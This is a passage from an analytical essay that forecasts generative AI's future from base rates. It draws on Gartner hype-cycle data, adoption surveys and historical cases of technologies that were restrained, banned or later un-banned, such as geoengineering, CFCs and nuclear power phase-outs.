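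Companies revived the field in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to work out which parts a customer's computer order required, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Other firms bought special computers to run expert systems, but the market for those machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work. Many expert systems also proved brittle and expensive to maintain. Japan started a large national project to build intelligent computers in 1982 and ended it ten years later with most of its goals unmet. In 2003, Linden and Fenn put expert systems among the AI technologies that had shrunk to niche uses.

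The Economist used this history against the claim that AI would recover as other technologies had, pointing out that versions of AI had gone through hype and despair for decades without reaching the plateau, the final stage of the cycle. That is only true if AI is treated as a single entry. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* describes computer vision, which lets machines interpret images, as already on the plateau. As David Karpf noted, people used to stop calling a technique AI once it worked, so parts of the field became known by other names while the AI label went back to the trough.

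The effect of the AI winters on a base rate depends on whether we count the whole field or individual methods. The field fell into the trough twice and came out both times. The record for methods is much worse, because expert systems never regained their old standing. The revival came from a different method, neural networks, which learn from examples and which most researchers had neglected for long periods.

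In both AI winters, money disappeared when results disappointed, and the same could happen to generative AI, which also depends on investors. But neither winter took a technology away from a mass public, because early AI programs had only hundreds or thousands of users, mostly in universities, government agencies and large companies. Like the dot-com and railway busts, the winters provide evidence about funding, but unlike those busts, they provide no evidence about whether ordinary users stay after a crash.

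### Generative AI on the chart

Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in August 2023. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* reports that Gartner put the technology just past the peak in June 2024, and describes a view then spreading among banks and research firms that generative AI was here to stay but that companies had promised far too much. Gartner's 2025 chart for AI placed it in the trough of disillusionment. BigDATAwire (2025) attributed this partly to customers being poorly prepared, with only 43 percent considering their data ready for AI.

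Gartner's 2026 chart for generative AI divided the technology into 30 entries. None had reached the plateau, according to the journalist Hwang, who summarized an account in The Register for the Korean outlet Digital Today. Applications such as coding assistants, image and video generators and summarizing tools were on the slope of enlightenment. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) calls large language models the most mature entry and expects chatbots and other generative AI applications to reach the plateau soon.

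So Gartner's analysts think the recovery has begun, at least for applications. The Economist's 40 percent was the chance that a technology in the trough would come out, so it doesn't apply to one already on the slope. The relevant rate there is the chance of going on to wide use, which must be higher. However, the positions come from different charts, so they don't trace one entry from peak to slope. Gartner could also move the applications back if companies lose patience, and Linden and Fenn describe technologies that went around the cycle more than once.

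The 2026 chart suggests that a technology's position on the curve has little to do with how widely it is used. Hwang reports that more than half of the target markets have adopted generative AI applications. By Linden and Fenn's figures, a technology reaches the plateau at about 30 percent adoption, so these applications should already be well onto it. Either Gartner has changed its thresholds since 2003, or its analysts are placing the applications earlier on the curve because of the errors they make and the disputes over intellectual property, which Hwang says remain concerns.

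Estimates of AI adoption in 2024 also depended heavily on whose use was counted. The Economist cited the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, in which about 5 percent of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services. By Linden and Fenn's figures, a technology with 5 percent adoption is still near the bottom of the slope. In the same month, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that nearly 40 percent had used generative AI, which is above the level at which mainstream adoption begins. Many workers were using chatbots on their own initiative at companies that would have told the Census Bureau they did not use AI.

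The survey of individuals is the closer match for the question of whether 500 million people will use generative AI every week in 2036. The hype-cycle count fits the question of how many companies will find that AI pays.

### After "easy come, easy go"

The Economist ended its article by calling the hype cycle an imperfect guide to AI's future and "easy come, easy go" a better one. Part of its evidence was that the share of American companies using AI had slipped since the start of 2024, from a little above 5 percent to about 5 percent. In the same Census survey, the share then rose, passing 9 percent by August 2025. The bureau later broadened its question to cover AI in any part of a business, so more recent figures are higher but not comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users of ChatGPT in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025.

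Companies remained disappointed with AI while their use of it was growing. In a 2026 Gartner survey, only 22 percent of organizations had successfully spread AI across several business units or reorganized themselves around it. Gartner (2026) reports that 17 percent of organizations have deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and that more than 60 percent expect to within two years. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Companies can cancel many projects and still use more AI each year if they start new projects faster than they end old ones.

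The growth since 2024 is consistent with The Economist's count. If six in ten technologies stay in the trough, four in ten come out, and generative AI may be among them. The weak point in the argument was treating a small fall in one survey as a sign of which group generative AI belonged to. The Census Bureau surveys a sample of businesses every two weeks, and a change of half a percentage point over a few months could easily have been noise or a pause.

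## Technologies that were restrained or given up

Most of the technologies that stayed in Gartner's trough had disappointed their customers. Others never spread, or stopped spreading, because of restraint, which is a deliberate choice not to develop or use a technology by someone who had reason to want it. William Dally denied that restraint could work on AI when he told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. The history of restraint also bears on the question about a chatbot ban in a G20 country by the end of 2036.

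### Two collections of cases

Besides his scale of lost technologies, Matthijs Maas keeps a list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though he admits that many need much more work. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing or using a technology. He distinguishes decisions that one actor made alone, that several actors coordinated, and that outsiders imposed. He also rates, by his own judgment, how strong the restraint was and how well each case carries over to advanced AI.

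Maas's list is much broader than the definition. One of his examples of delay is the flying shuttle, a weaving device introduced only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, though nobody had decided against it. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, which is closer to a misunderstanding than to restraint. Other entries may be inaccurate. Maas includes a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns of Japan, but historians have found that villagers kept many guns in that period, mostly to protect their crops from animals.

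The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes a case only if an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and gave it up because it would harm other people. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then work through a set list of questions about each one, including how much value the actor gave up. By October 2023 they had investigated three cases, according to the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They had listed another eleven as plausible, including fracking and genetically modified crops.

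Maas's list can include a government cancelling an aircraft because it costs too much, but AI Impacts' definition excludes such cases. This stricter definition fits a ban on chatbots better, since the people who want a ban mostly worry about harm to others. But AI Impacts has too few finished cases to calculate a rate.

### Geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, where large volcanic eruptions also put them. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

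No single actor could collect those trillions. Heninger thinks a large country acting alone would gain roughly $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the world's gain. A coastal city could build levees for about the same money or less, and an oil company trying to protect its market would gain little and might lose customers. So the temptation for any one actor was real but much smaller than the world's total gain would suggest.

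Scientists at first held back from writing about geoengineering, publishing only one or two papers a year before 2006. Then the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen called for research, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Opposition has since focused on outdoor experiments. Heninger says that most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, that government funders tend to follow their advice, and that environmental groups campaign against any proposed experiment.

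The best-known experiment was SCoPEx, led by the Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch. They wanted to release a small amount of material from a high-altitude balloon and measure how the particles behaved. Their first flight, planned for June 2021 over Kiruna in northern Sweden, would not have released any particles (The Harvard Crimson, 2021). The Swedish Space Corporation still called it off under pressure from the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people. In a letter later quoted by The Harvard Crimson, the council warned of a "moral hazard", usually the worry that the prospect of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. The council also objected to any technology for manipulating the atmosphere and to the lack of rules for its use.

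No law forbade the flight. The team suspended its work in August 2023, and Keutsch gave up the experiment the following March, as Shaw and Stock announced for Harvard in *An Update on SCoPEx*. He told a reporter that it was time to pursue other research in the field, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. A change of interests may therefore have played a part, though by then he had waited nearly three years for a flight.

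The opponents stopped an experiment, but the trillions of dollars are the value of a technology that might not work acceptably. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, reports that the particles could start lowering global temperatures within months, but that climate models disagree about whether some regions would get more rain or less. If the spraying stopped suddenly, temperatures could jump. Gruener (2026), who favors the research, writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades of papers nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that this is partly circular, because opponents object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, and their opposition stops researchers from finding out.

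The restraint now seems to be weakening. In 2022 the company Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulfur dioxide in Mexico, and stopped working there only after the government said it would prohibit geoengineering. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the startup hopes to sell to governments. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes a growing number of small outdoor experiments, though the public has strongly resisted them when it learned of them. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a three-day summit on climate intervention in October 2026, only a few years after hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding for the field.

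Formal law has contributed little to restraint on geoengineering. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) counts 70 bills against climate or weather modification in 29 American states in the latest legislative session, one of which became law. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have bans, but at least in Florida, nobody was doing what the ban forbids. Geoengineering is still a censored case, because governments that have held back for about half a century could still go ahead.

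### Vaccine challenge trials

Researchers usually test a vaccine by giving it to thousands of people, giving others a placebo, and waiting to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial they infect the volunteers on purpose, so they need far fewer people and much less time. In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed replacing the last stage of testing for Covid-19 vaccines with challenge trials, and suggested that this might save many months. Members of the public began volunteering almost at once.

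Each volunteer's risk of dying was small. By the end of that month, data from China indicated a death rate of about 0.03 percent among infected young people, so a trial with 500 volunteers would have had at most a 15 percent chance of killing anyone. British researchers later estimated the risk for healthy young adults at 1 in 250,000. But doctors knew little about Covid-19's lasting effects, and some scientists feared that even one death would damage public trust in vaccines.

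Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca decided against challenge trials, in which volunteers are deliberately infected. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, gives a mostly practical explanation. Preparing a suitable strain of the virus and getting approval could have taken from a few months to more than a year. The American government put more than $18 billion into testing and manufacturing several vaccines at once, so companies did not need early results to decide which ones to back. Pfizer and Moderna began enrolling people in large conventional trials on 27 July 2020. The virus was spreading so fast that they had results by November, and Rosenheck concludes that a conventional trial could finish sooner than a challenge trial and give regulators better data. British researchers first infected volunteers in March 2021, when several vaccines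 were already in use.

AI Impacts puts the value forgone by not running challenge trials at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimates they would have saved one to eight months and between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. That is 720,000 years of life for each month saved, so the estimate depends on how many months a challenge trial would have saved. If Rosenheck is right, it would have saved almost no time for the first vaccines, and the companies gave up almost nothing. Challenge trials could still have been valuable if those vaccines had failed.

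AI Impacts concedes part of this. Its researchers doubt that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling vaccines two months earlier, and they say the biggest reason to doubt all three of their cases is uncertainty about who would have profited.

Their explanation for the rarity of challenge trials in general is more convincing. Since 1974 American law has required committees called institutional review boards to approve research on human subjects. People blame a board if a trial it approved goes badly, but hardly anyone blames it for a useful trial that never took place. The restraint is only partial, though, as researchers start about 30 challenge trials a year, or 2 percent of all trials for infectious diseases, according to PharmaVoice.

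### CFCs and leaded gasoline

Generative AI has hundreds of millions of users, whereas geoengineering has never had any and challenge trials have never had many. Closer precedents are products that governments withdrew after the public had come to rely on them. One of AI Impacts' plausible cases, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), fits this description.

Engineers at General Motors developed CFCs in the late 1920s to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the gases would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of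 the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which committed rich countries to halving their use of CFCs. Later amendments ended production in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010, with a few exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers.

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had the most to lose, but by 1986 it supported international limits. It expected to sell the chemicals that would replace CFCs, so restraint cost it less than it seemed to. Some companies cheated. In the 2010s, scientists monitoring the atmosphere noticed that one CFC was declining more slowly than expected and traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

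Leaded gasoline took much longer to phase out. General Motors researchers found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Workers at the plants that made the compound died of lead poisoning in 1924, but oil companies sold leaded gasoline for decades afterward. The United States began restricting it in the 1970s, partly to protect health and partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters in new cars. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Small propeller planes still burn leaded fuel, so the technology survives by Kevin Kelly's test.

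When governments banned leaded gasoline and CFCs, drivers and refrigerator owners gave up very little because refiners and chemical companies had substitutes. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on one method of building chatbots, with companies switching to another. The number of weekly users need not fall. A ban on all chatbots would be more like a ban on refrigerators.

### Why people gave them up

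Countries may have held back from the atomic bomb more often than from any other technology. Maas writes that governments undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. If his total includes all nine, 71 to 76 percent of the programs ended without a lasting arsenal.

That percentage overstates how often governments freely gave up something they wanted. Some governments had only considered a program. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, but Iraq lost its program through war and inspections, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop. A country under American protection also had less need for its own bomb. The world as a whole has not given up nuclear weapons.

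Most of the cases fall under five main causes.

| Main cause | Examples | What it might look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost or technical failure | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Users won't pay what the computing costs |
| Politics | OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network; French hovertrains | A government or ministry blocks a rival's project |
| Treaty | CFCs after 1987 | Major powers agree to limit training and inspect data centers |
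| Moral objection | Geoengineering experiments; some challenge trials | Scientists, funders and customers refuse to take part |
| A good substitute | Leaded gasoline | Something else does the same work with less harm |

Many cases fit more than one row, and the best-remembered explanation isn't always the main one. American aircraft stopped seeding clouds over Southeast Asia in 1972, after newspapers had exposed the operation. Maas says that treaties ended the weather control programs of the Vietnam War, but countries did not sign the convention against weather warfare until 1977. Project Westford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, went ahead in 1963 and worked, although Maas says that the United States abandoned it. Astronomers had protested, but communications satellites soon did the job better.

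The two collections classify one case differently. Project Excalibur was an American attempt in the 1980s to destroy incoming missiles with a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Maas includes it among weapons that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts lists it separately from the cases in which concern for other people may have mattered. Many physicists would add a simpler reason, that the tests never showed it would work.

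### Why the lists give no base rate

To calculate how often people restrain a tempting technology, a forecaster would need to know how many tempting technologies there have been. Suppose 80 of Maas's 160 candidates are genuine cases of restraint. If people have been seriously tempted by 400 technologies, the rate of restraint is 20 percent. If they have been tempted by 8,000, it is 1 percent. Nobody has listed all the tempting technologies, and it isn't obvious what would belong on the list.

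Maas thinks his own list is too short, because a technology that nobody built leaves few records. Historians remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the proposals that were canceled. The hydrogen bomb is famous, but hardly anyone has heard of the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas concludes that people underestimate how common restraint is. He may be right, but a full count would also include forgotten technologies that were built without any argument, and those would lower the rate of restraint.

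It is also hard to tell whether a technology was abandoned because it didn't work or because people chose not to pursue it. Maas warns that people looking back tend to assume that an abandoned technology was never viable, and that governments would have raced to develop it if it had been. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because an agency whose project has failed may prefer to say that it acted responsibly. Nobody can yet say which explanation is right for geoengineering.

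Both collections also select on the outcome, as a list of fads does. So does *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which searched a database of AI incidents for cases in which the response included words such as "scrapped", "halted" or "withdrawal", and then studied why the organizations had given up. This is a sensible way to learn about reasons, but it can't show how often organizations abandon AI systems.

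A better class would start from a list written before the outcomes were known. In 1967, for example, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. A researcher could count how many succeeded, how many proved impossible, and how many were deliberately held back. The sample would be small and would reflect two men's interests, but it would at least let the researcher calculate the share that was held back.

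### Does AI resemble the restrained technologies?

Without a base rate, a forecaster can still ask whether AI has the features that seem to make restraint easier. Maas lists several from cases where one actor held back alone: long development with an uncertain payoff, no profitable products along the way, a single institution in control, and public aversion. He thinks AI lacks these features or has them only weakly. He published this in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so each feature is worth checking again.

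Companies now release better AI models several times a year, and customers can see the improvement, so development is no longer slow or uncertain in the relevant sense. Research on systems far beyond human ability could still prove long and uncertain, but companies don't have to reach that goal to sell products.

AI companies no longer lack products to sell during development. They charge for every generation of their models, whereas the builders of a nuclear-powered aircraft have nothing to sell until it flies. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as evidence that companies expect to capture it. Whether the products will cover their costs is less certain, but paying customers give a company a strong reason to continue.

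Control is more mixed. A single Soviet committee could end OGAS, while many organizations in several countries build language models, and some let anyone download them. But Heninger points out that several stages of the AI hardware supply chain depend on one company or a few. Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. This weakens Dally's claim that nobody controls a chokepoint, at least for training new models, but it matters much less for models that people have already downloaded.

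Public aversion to AI is stronger than when Maas wrote. Teachers complain that chatbots stop students from thinking, and graduates fear for their jobs. Yet many people who dislike AI also use it, whereas the public never used death dust, the radiological weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned.

AI Impacts gives two more reasons why AI is harder to restrain. The taboo on geoengineering worked in a small field at an early stage, but thousands of researchers have already built careers in AI. A nuclear reactor under construction is also easy to spot, whereas a data center training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

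These features deserve only moderate weight, because Maas drew them from restrained technologies without comparing those with technologies that people built. NASA landed people on the Moon even though the project took years, had an uncertain outcome, offered nothing to sell along the way and depended on one agency.

### Luddites and partial bans

People who think opposition to AI will fail usually cite workers who fought a machine. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* begins with Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice who wrote to the city's ruler in the early 1470s to denounce the printing press. He complained that cheap books were corrupting young readers and that printers were ruining scribes, but the ruler ignored him. The article's main example is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke into workshops and smashed machines in the 1810s. The government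 sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine breaking punishable by death.

The article explains these defeats by comparing the number of winners and losers. The British textile industry employed as many as a million people, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, most of them skilled workers whose trades the law had once protected. Everyone else could expect cheaper cloth. AI might likewise hurt junior lawyers while making legal help cheaper for everybody else. The article concedes that the professionals AI threatens are more numerous than the Luddites were and have far more influence over politics and the press.

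The comparison has two weaknesses as a forecast. Printing presses and textile machines are famous partly because they spread despite opposition, so a list of such cases will make opposition look hopeless. The article also claims only that workers have very rarely managed to block a technology entirely and in the long run, so opponents who are bound to lose by 2100 could still win a ban that lasts through 2036. Some delays have been much longer than that. Muslim printers in Istanbul did not publish books in Ottoman Turkish until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg, although historians disagree about how much scribes and religious objections had to do with it.

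Heninger argues that restricting a technology is much more common than the Luddite story suggests. Responding to people who think that stopping AI would take a global police state, he says that ordinary regulation has often stopped one industry in some countries while the rest of society carried on. His main example is American nuclear power. He also mentions the genetic modification of human embryos, which one Chinese researcher carried through to birth before the authorities arrested him. No country openly has a biological weapons program, though the Soviet Union secretly continued its own after signing the treaty against such weapons.

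He thinks a national ban can have wide effects because most of an industry's innovation happens in one or a few cities. When regulators crush one of these clusters, it usually does not reappear abroad. He admits that almost all of his evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. That is more than enough for a forecast that ends in 2036, but little help to someone who wants to stop AI for a thousand years.

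Transformer's cases are mostly about displaced workers trying to stop a technology everywhere, while Heninger's are mostly about governments and professional bodies restricting one in particular places, so both arguments can be right. The question about a chatbot ban is closer to Heninger's cases, since a ban by a single G20 member would be enough. Suppose each of the G20's 19 member countries had a 2 percent chance of imposing such a ban by 2036. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one ban would be 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 32 percent. If they all acted together, it would be 2 percent.

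Heninger's case is stronger for AI systems that don't exist yet than for chatbots. He says preventing an invention is much easier than stopping other countries from copying it, and companies have already invented chatbots. Some current plans for restraint focus on new systems. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers an agreement that would let people go on using existing AI systems, while governments would limit the computing power used to train new models, track chip production, move large groups of chips into monitored data centers, and restrict some research. If governments adopted such a plan tomorrow, generative AI could still have 500 million weekly users in 2036.

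Most of the technologies in Heninger's cases were also stopped before many people had used them. The CFC and leaded gasoline bans came after mass use, but good substitutes were available. A government that banned chatbots would take them away from millions of its citizens and have no comparable substitute to offer.

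## Restrictions that were later lifted

Governments sometimes lift restrictions on a technology. A forecaster who counts only how often they impose restrictions will overestimate how many are in force at any later date, so the forecaster must also estimate how often restrictions end.

### A model with two states

Suppose that in every country a technology is either free or restricted. Each year a share r of the free countries restricts it, and a share s of the restricted countries frees it. If p is the share of countries with a restriction, it gains r(1 − p) over the year and loses sp. It stops changing when the gain equals the loss, and solving r(1 − p) = sp gives

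p = r/(r + s).

Suppose 100 countries all start free, with r at 1 percent a year and s at 4 percent. In the long run, 1/(1 + 4) of them, or 20 percent, will have a restriction in force. The gap to that share shrinks by 5 percent (r + s) each year, so about 8 countries have a restriction after ten years and 18 after fifty. The average restriction lasts 1/s, or 25 years.

People who call a technology unstoppable in effect assume that r, the rate at which countries ban it, is zero. People who treat a past ban as proof that a technology can be stopped for good assume that s, the rate at which bans are lifted, is zero. If s were zero, 63 of the 100 countries would have a ban after a century, and all of them would eventually.

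Some forecasts depend on one rate much more than the other. If the average restriction lasted two years instead of 25, only 2 of the 100 countries would have one in force after ten years, but about 10 would have had one at some point. The number of people using a technology in 2036 depends on the bans in force then, so both rates matter. The question about a G20 chatbot ban counts a ban even if the government later lifts it, so the answer depends mostly on r.

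### Nuclear power in Italy

Italy had four nuclear power stations when a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986. In a referendum in November 1987, more than 70 percent of voters backed each of three proposals to repeal laws that helped the industry, such as one that let the government overrule local councils on where to build. None of the proposals required a plant to close, but politicians took the result as a vote against nuclear power, and the last two plants closed in 1990.

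By 2011 the Italian government was planning to build reactors again. That March a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the government suspended its plans. In June, 94 percent of voters rejected new reactors, according to *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) from World Nuclear News, the nuclear industry's own news service. Both votes came soon after an accident, and AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power still cite such accidents decades later.

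Opinion changed anyway. In 2021 a third of Italians were willing to reconsider nuclear energy, and in a June 2026 survey about 55 percent supported next-generation plants. The two polls asked different questions, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. Support was strongest among young people, who have no memory of Chernobyl. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's government argued that Italy needed nuclear power to meet its climate targets, supply growing demand, and reduce the dependence on imported energy that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had exposed. The lower house passed its nuclear bill in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate gave final approval on 23 September by 81 to 51.

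The law gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites (ABC News, *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, 2026), but it does not authorize any reactor. Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its old plants, and a single small reactor might cost 3 to 6 billion euros. The French developer Nuward and its Italian partners hope to have one running by 2035. Even if they succeed, Italy will have gone 45 years without producing nuclear power, although the legal restriction lasted 39.

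Italians kept using nuclear electricity after their country stopped producing it, because Italy became one of Europe's largest importers of it. A national ban on producing something can have little effect on its use if people can import it. Using a foreign chatbot would be even easier, since it requires only an internet connection.

### Germany's "irreversible" exit

Gerhard Schröder's government agreed with Germany's power companies in 2001 to close their reactors gradually. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government gave the reactors an average of twelve more years, but she reversed course after the Fukushima disaster a few months later. A law of August 2011 closed eight reactors at once and required the rest to close by the end of 2022. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until April 2023. Before Fukushima, nuclear power had supplied about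 a quarter of the country's electricity.

In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said of Germany's nuclear exit, "The decision is irreversible." He also agreed that leaving nuclear power had been a strategic mistake, according to a news agency report carried by Environment Africa Magazine, *Germany’s phase-out of nuclear energy irreversible, says Merz* (2026). Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) reports that members of his own party contradicted him. A claim that a ban is irreversible deserves the same scrutiny as a claim that a technology is.

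Former managers of German nuclear plants made the opposite case in a letter to Merz that June (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). They consider a restart technically feasible and cite a report concluding that engineers could modernize up to 14 reactors. A pro-nuclear group helped write the report, which assumes that demolition stops in January 2027. The managers admit that the plants' owners have no interest in a restart under present rules. Parliament can change the law quickly, but every year of demolition makes the exit more expensive to undo. Merz's claim was therefore too strong when he made it, but it is becoming more accurate.

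### Belgium, Switzerland and Spain

Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close all seven of its nuclear reactors and build no more. It later postponed some closures, and after Russia invaded Ukraine the government agreed with the French owner, Engie, to keep two reactors running until 2035. In May 2025 parliament repealed the 2003 law by a large majority. Two reactors still closed that September and December, leaving two of the seven in operation.

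The Belgian government now wants to buy the whole fleet, including the closed reactors. The government and Engie disagree about the price and have extended their talks to 12 December 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that the prime minister has draft laws ready to compel a sale if the talks fail.

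Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear plants in 2017 but let existing ones keep running. Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban, as Federalna's *Švicarski parlament podržao ukidanje zabrane izgradnje novih nuklearnih elektrana* (2026) reports. Left-wing and centrist parties then collected signatures for a referendum to keep it. On 19 October the Federal Chancellery confirmed 78,922 valid signatures, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Legge federale sull'energia nucleare, referendum riuscito* (2026). The referendum required 50,000, so voters will decide whether to lift the ban.

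Spain still gets about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear plants it planned to close. Conservative parties that favor nuclear power won the general election on 29 November 2026, which puts the plan in doubt. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) cautions that energy was not the deciding issue in the election.

### How often do nuclear bans end?

Two older cases help to estimate s. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening a finished nuclear power station, and the country still has no nuclear power. In 1980 Swedes voted to phase out nuclear power, and parliament set a 2010 deadline. In 2010 parliament instead voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones.

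| Country | Restriction began | Restriction ended | Years in force by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1978 | Still in force | 48 |
| Sweden | 1980 | 2010 | 30 |
| Italy | 1987 | 2026 | 39 |
| Belgium | 2003 | 2025 | 22 |
| Germany | 2011 | Still in force | 15 |
| Switzerland | 2017 | Still in force | 9 |

The six restrictions were in force for 163 years in total and three of them ended, so s is about 1.8 percent a year. The total has to include the years from the three restrictions that have not ended. Using only the three that ended would give three divided by 91 years, or 3.3 percent, which is biased because it selects cases by their outcome.

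If the chance of lifting a ban were 1.8 percent a year, Germany would have about a 17 percent chance of lifting its ban within ten years. The estimate is fragile, since the annual rate would rise to about 2.5 percent if Switzerland voted to lift its ban.

We can also estimate r roughly. About 35 countries have built commercial reactors, and they have had them for a combined 1,500 years or so. Six restrictions in that time make r about 0.4 percent a year, so the long-run share of countries with a restriction would be 0.4/(0.4 + 1.8), or 18 percent. The table is an informal list of European cases, so r is probably somewhat higher.

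The countries also did not decide independently. Fukushima moved Germany, Italy and Switzerland toward restriction, and the invasion of Ukraine helped move Belgium and Italy away from it. The three endings may therefore provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. Lists of restraint also go out of date as policies change. AI Impacts' list, last edited in October 2023, describes Italy's and Germany's rejection of nuclear power as lasting to the present, which is no longer true of Italy.

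### Supersonic flight and landmines

The United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land in 1973, mainly because of sonic booms. In 1964 the government had tested public tolerance by making more than a thousand booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and thousands of residents complained. Under the ban, Concorde could fly at full speed only over water. When the airline Braniff flew it between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, it had to stay just below the speed of sound.

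In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal its 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land within 180 days and replace it with a noise standard. No airline has flown a supersonic airliner since Concorde's last flight in 2003. Lifting a restriction cannot bring back a technology that has no aircraft, factories or customers left, so a forecast that assumes a technology is in use because it is legal will be too optimistic.

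Antipersonnel mines came back much faster, because armies already knew how to make and use them. More than 160 countries had joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty banning these mines, and none left for a quarter of a century. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were withdrawing because they feared a Russian attack, and their withdrawals have since taken effect.

By the end of 2025 the treaty's members had accumulated roughly 4,000 country-years of membership, so five withdrawals amount to about one per 800 country-years. But five of the eight members that bordered Russia left, and a sixth, Ukraine, announced that it was suspending the treaty. In 2024, a forecaster who used the whole membership would have put the chance of Finland leaving the following year close to zero, while one who looked only at Russia's neighbors would have had no earlier withdrawals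 to count. To find the right rate, either forecaster would have had to notice that the war had changed the reason for keeping the ban.

### The search for bans that were fully reversed

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examines a worry about pausing AI. If governments stopped AI development for five years while chips kept improving, AI capabilities might jump when the pause ended, which could be more dangerous than steady progress. The researcher looked for such a jump in several hundred graphs of technological progress and also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed.

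The post discusses one restriction that was fully reversed, the American prohibition of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after it ended than before it began. The researcher could not find good data on production costs, so it is unclear whether alcohol makers improved their methods during the ban.

In 1974, American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They replaced the halt with strict guidelines in 1975 and have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

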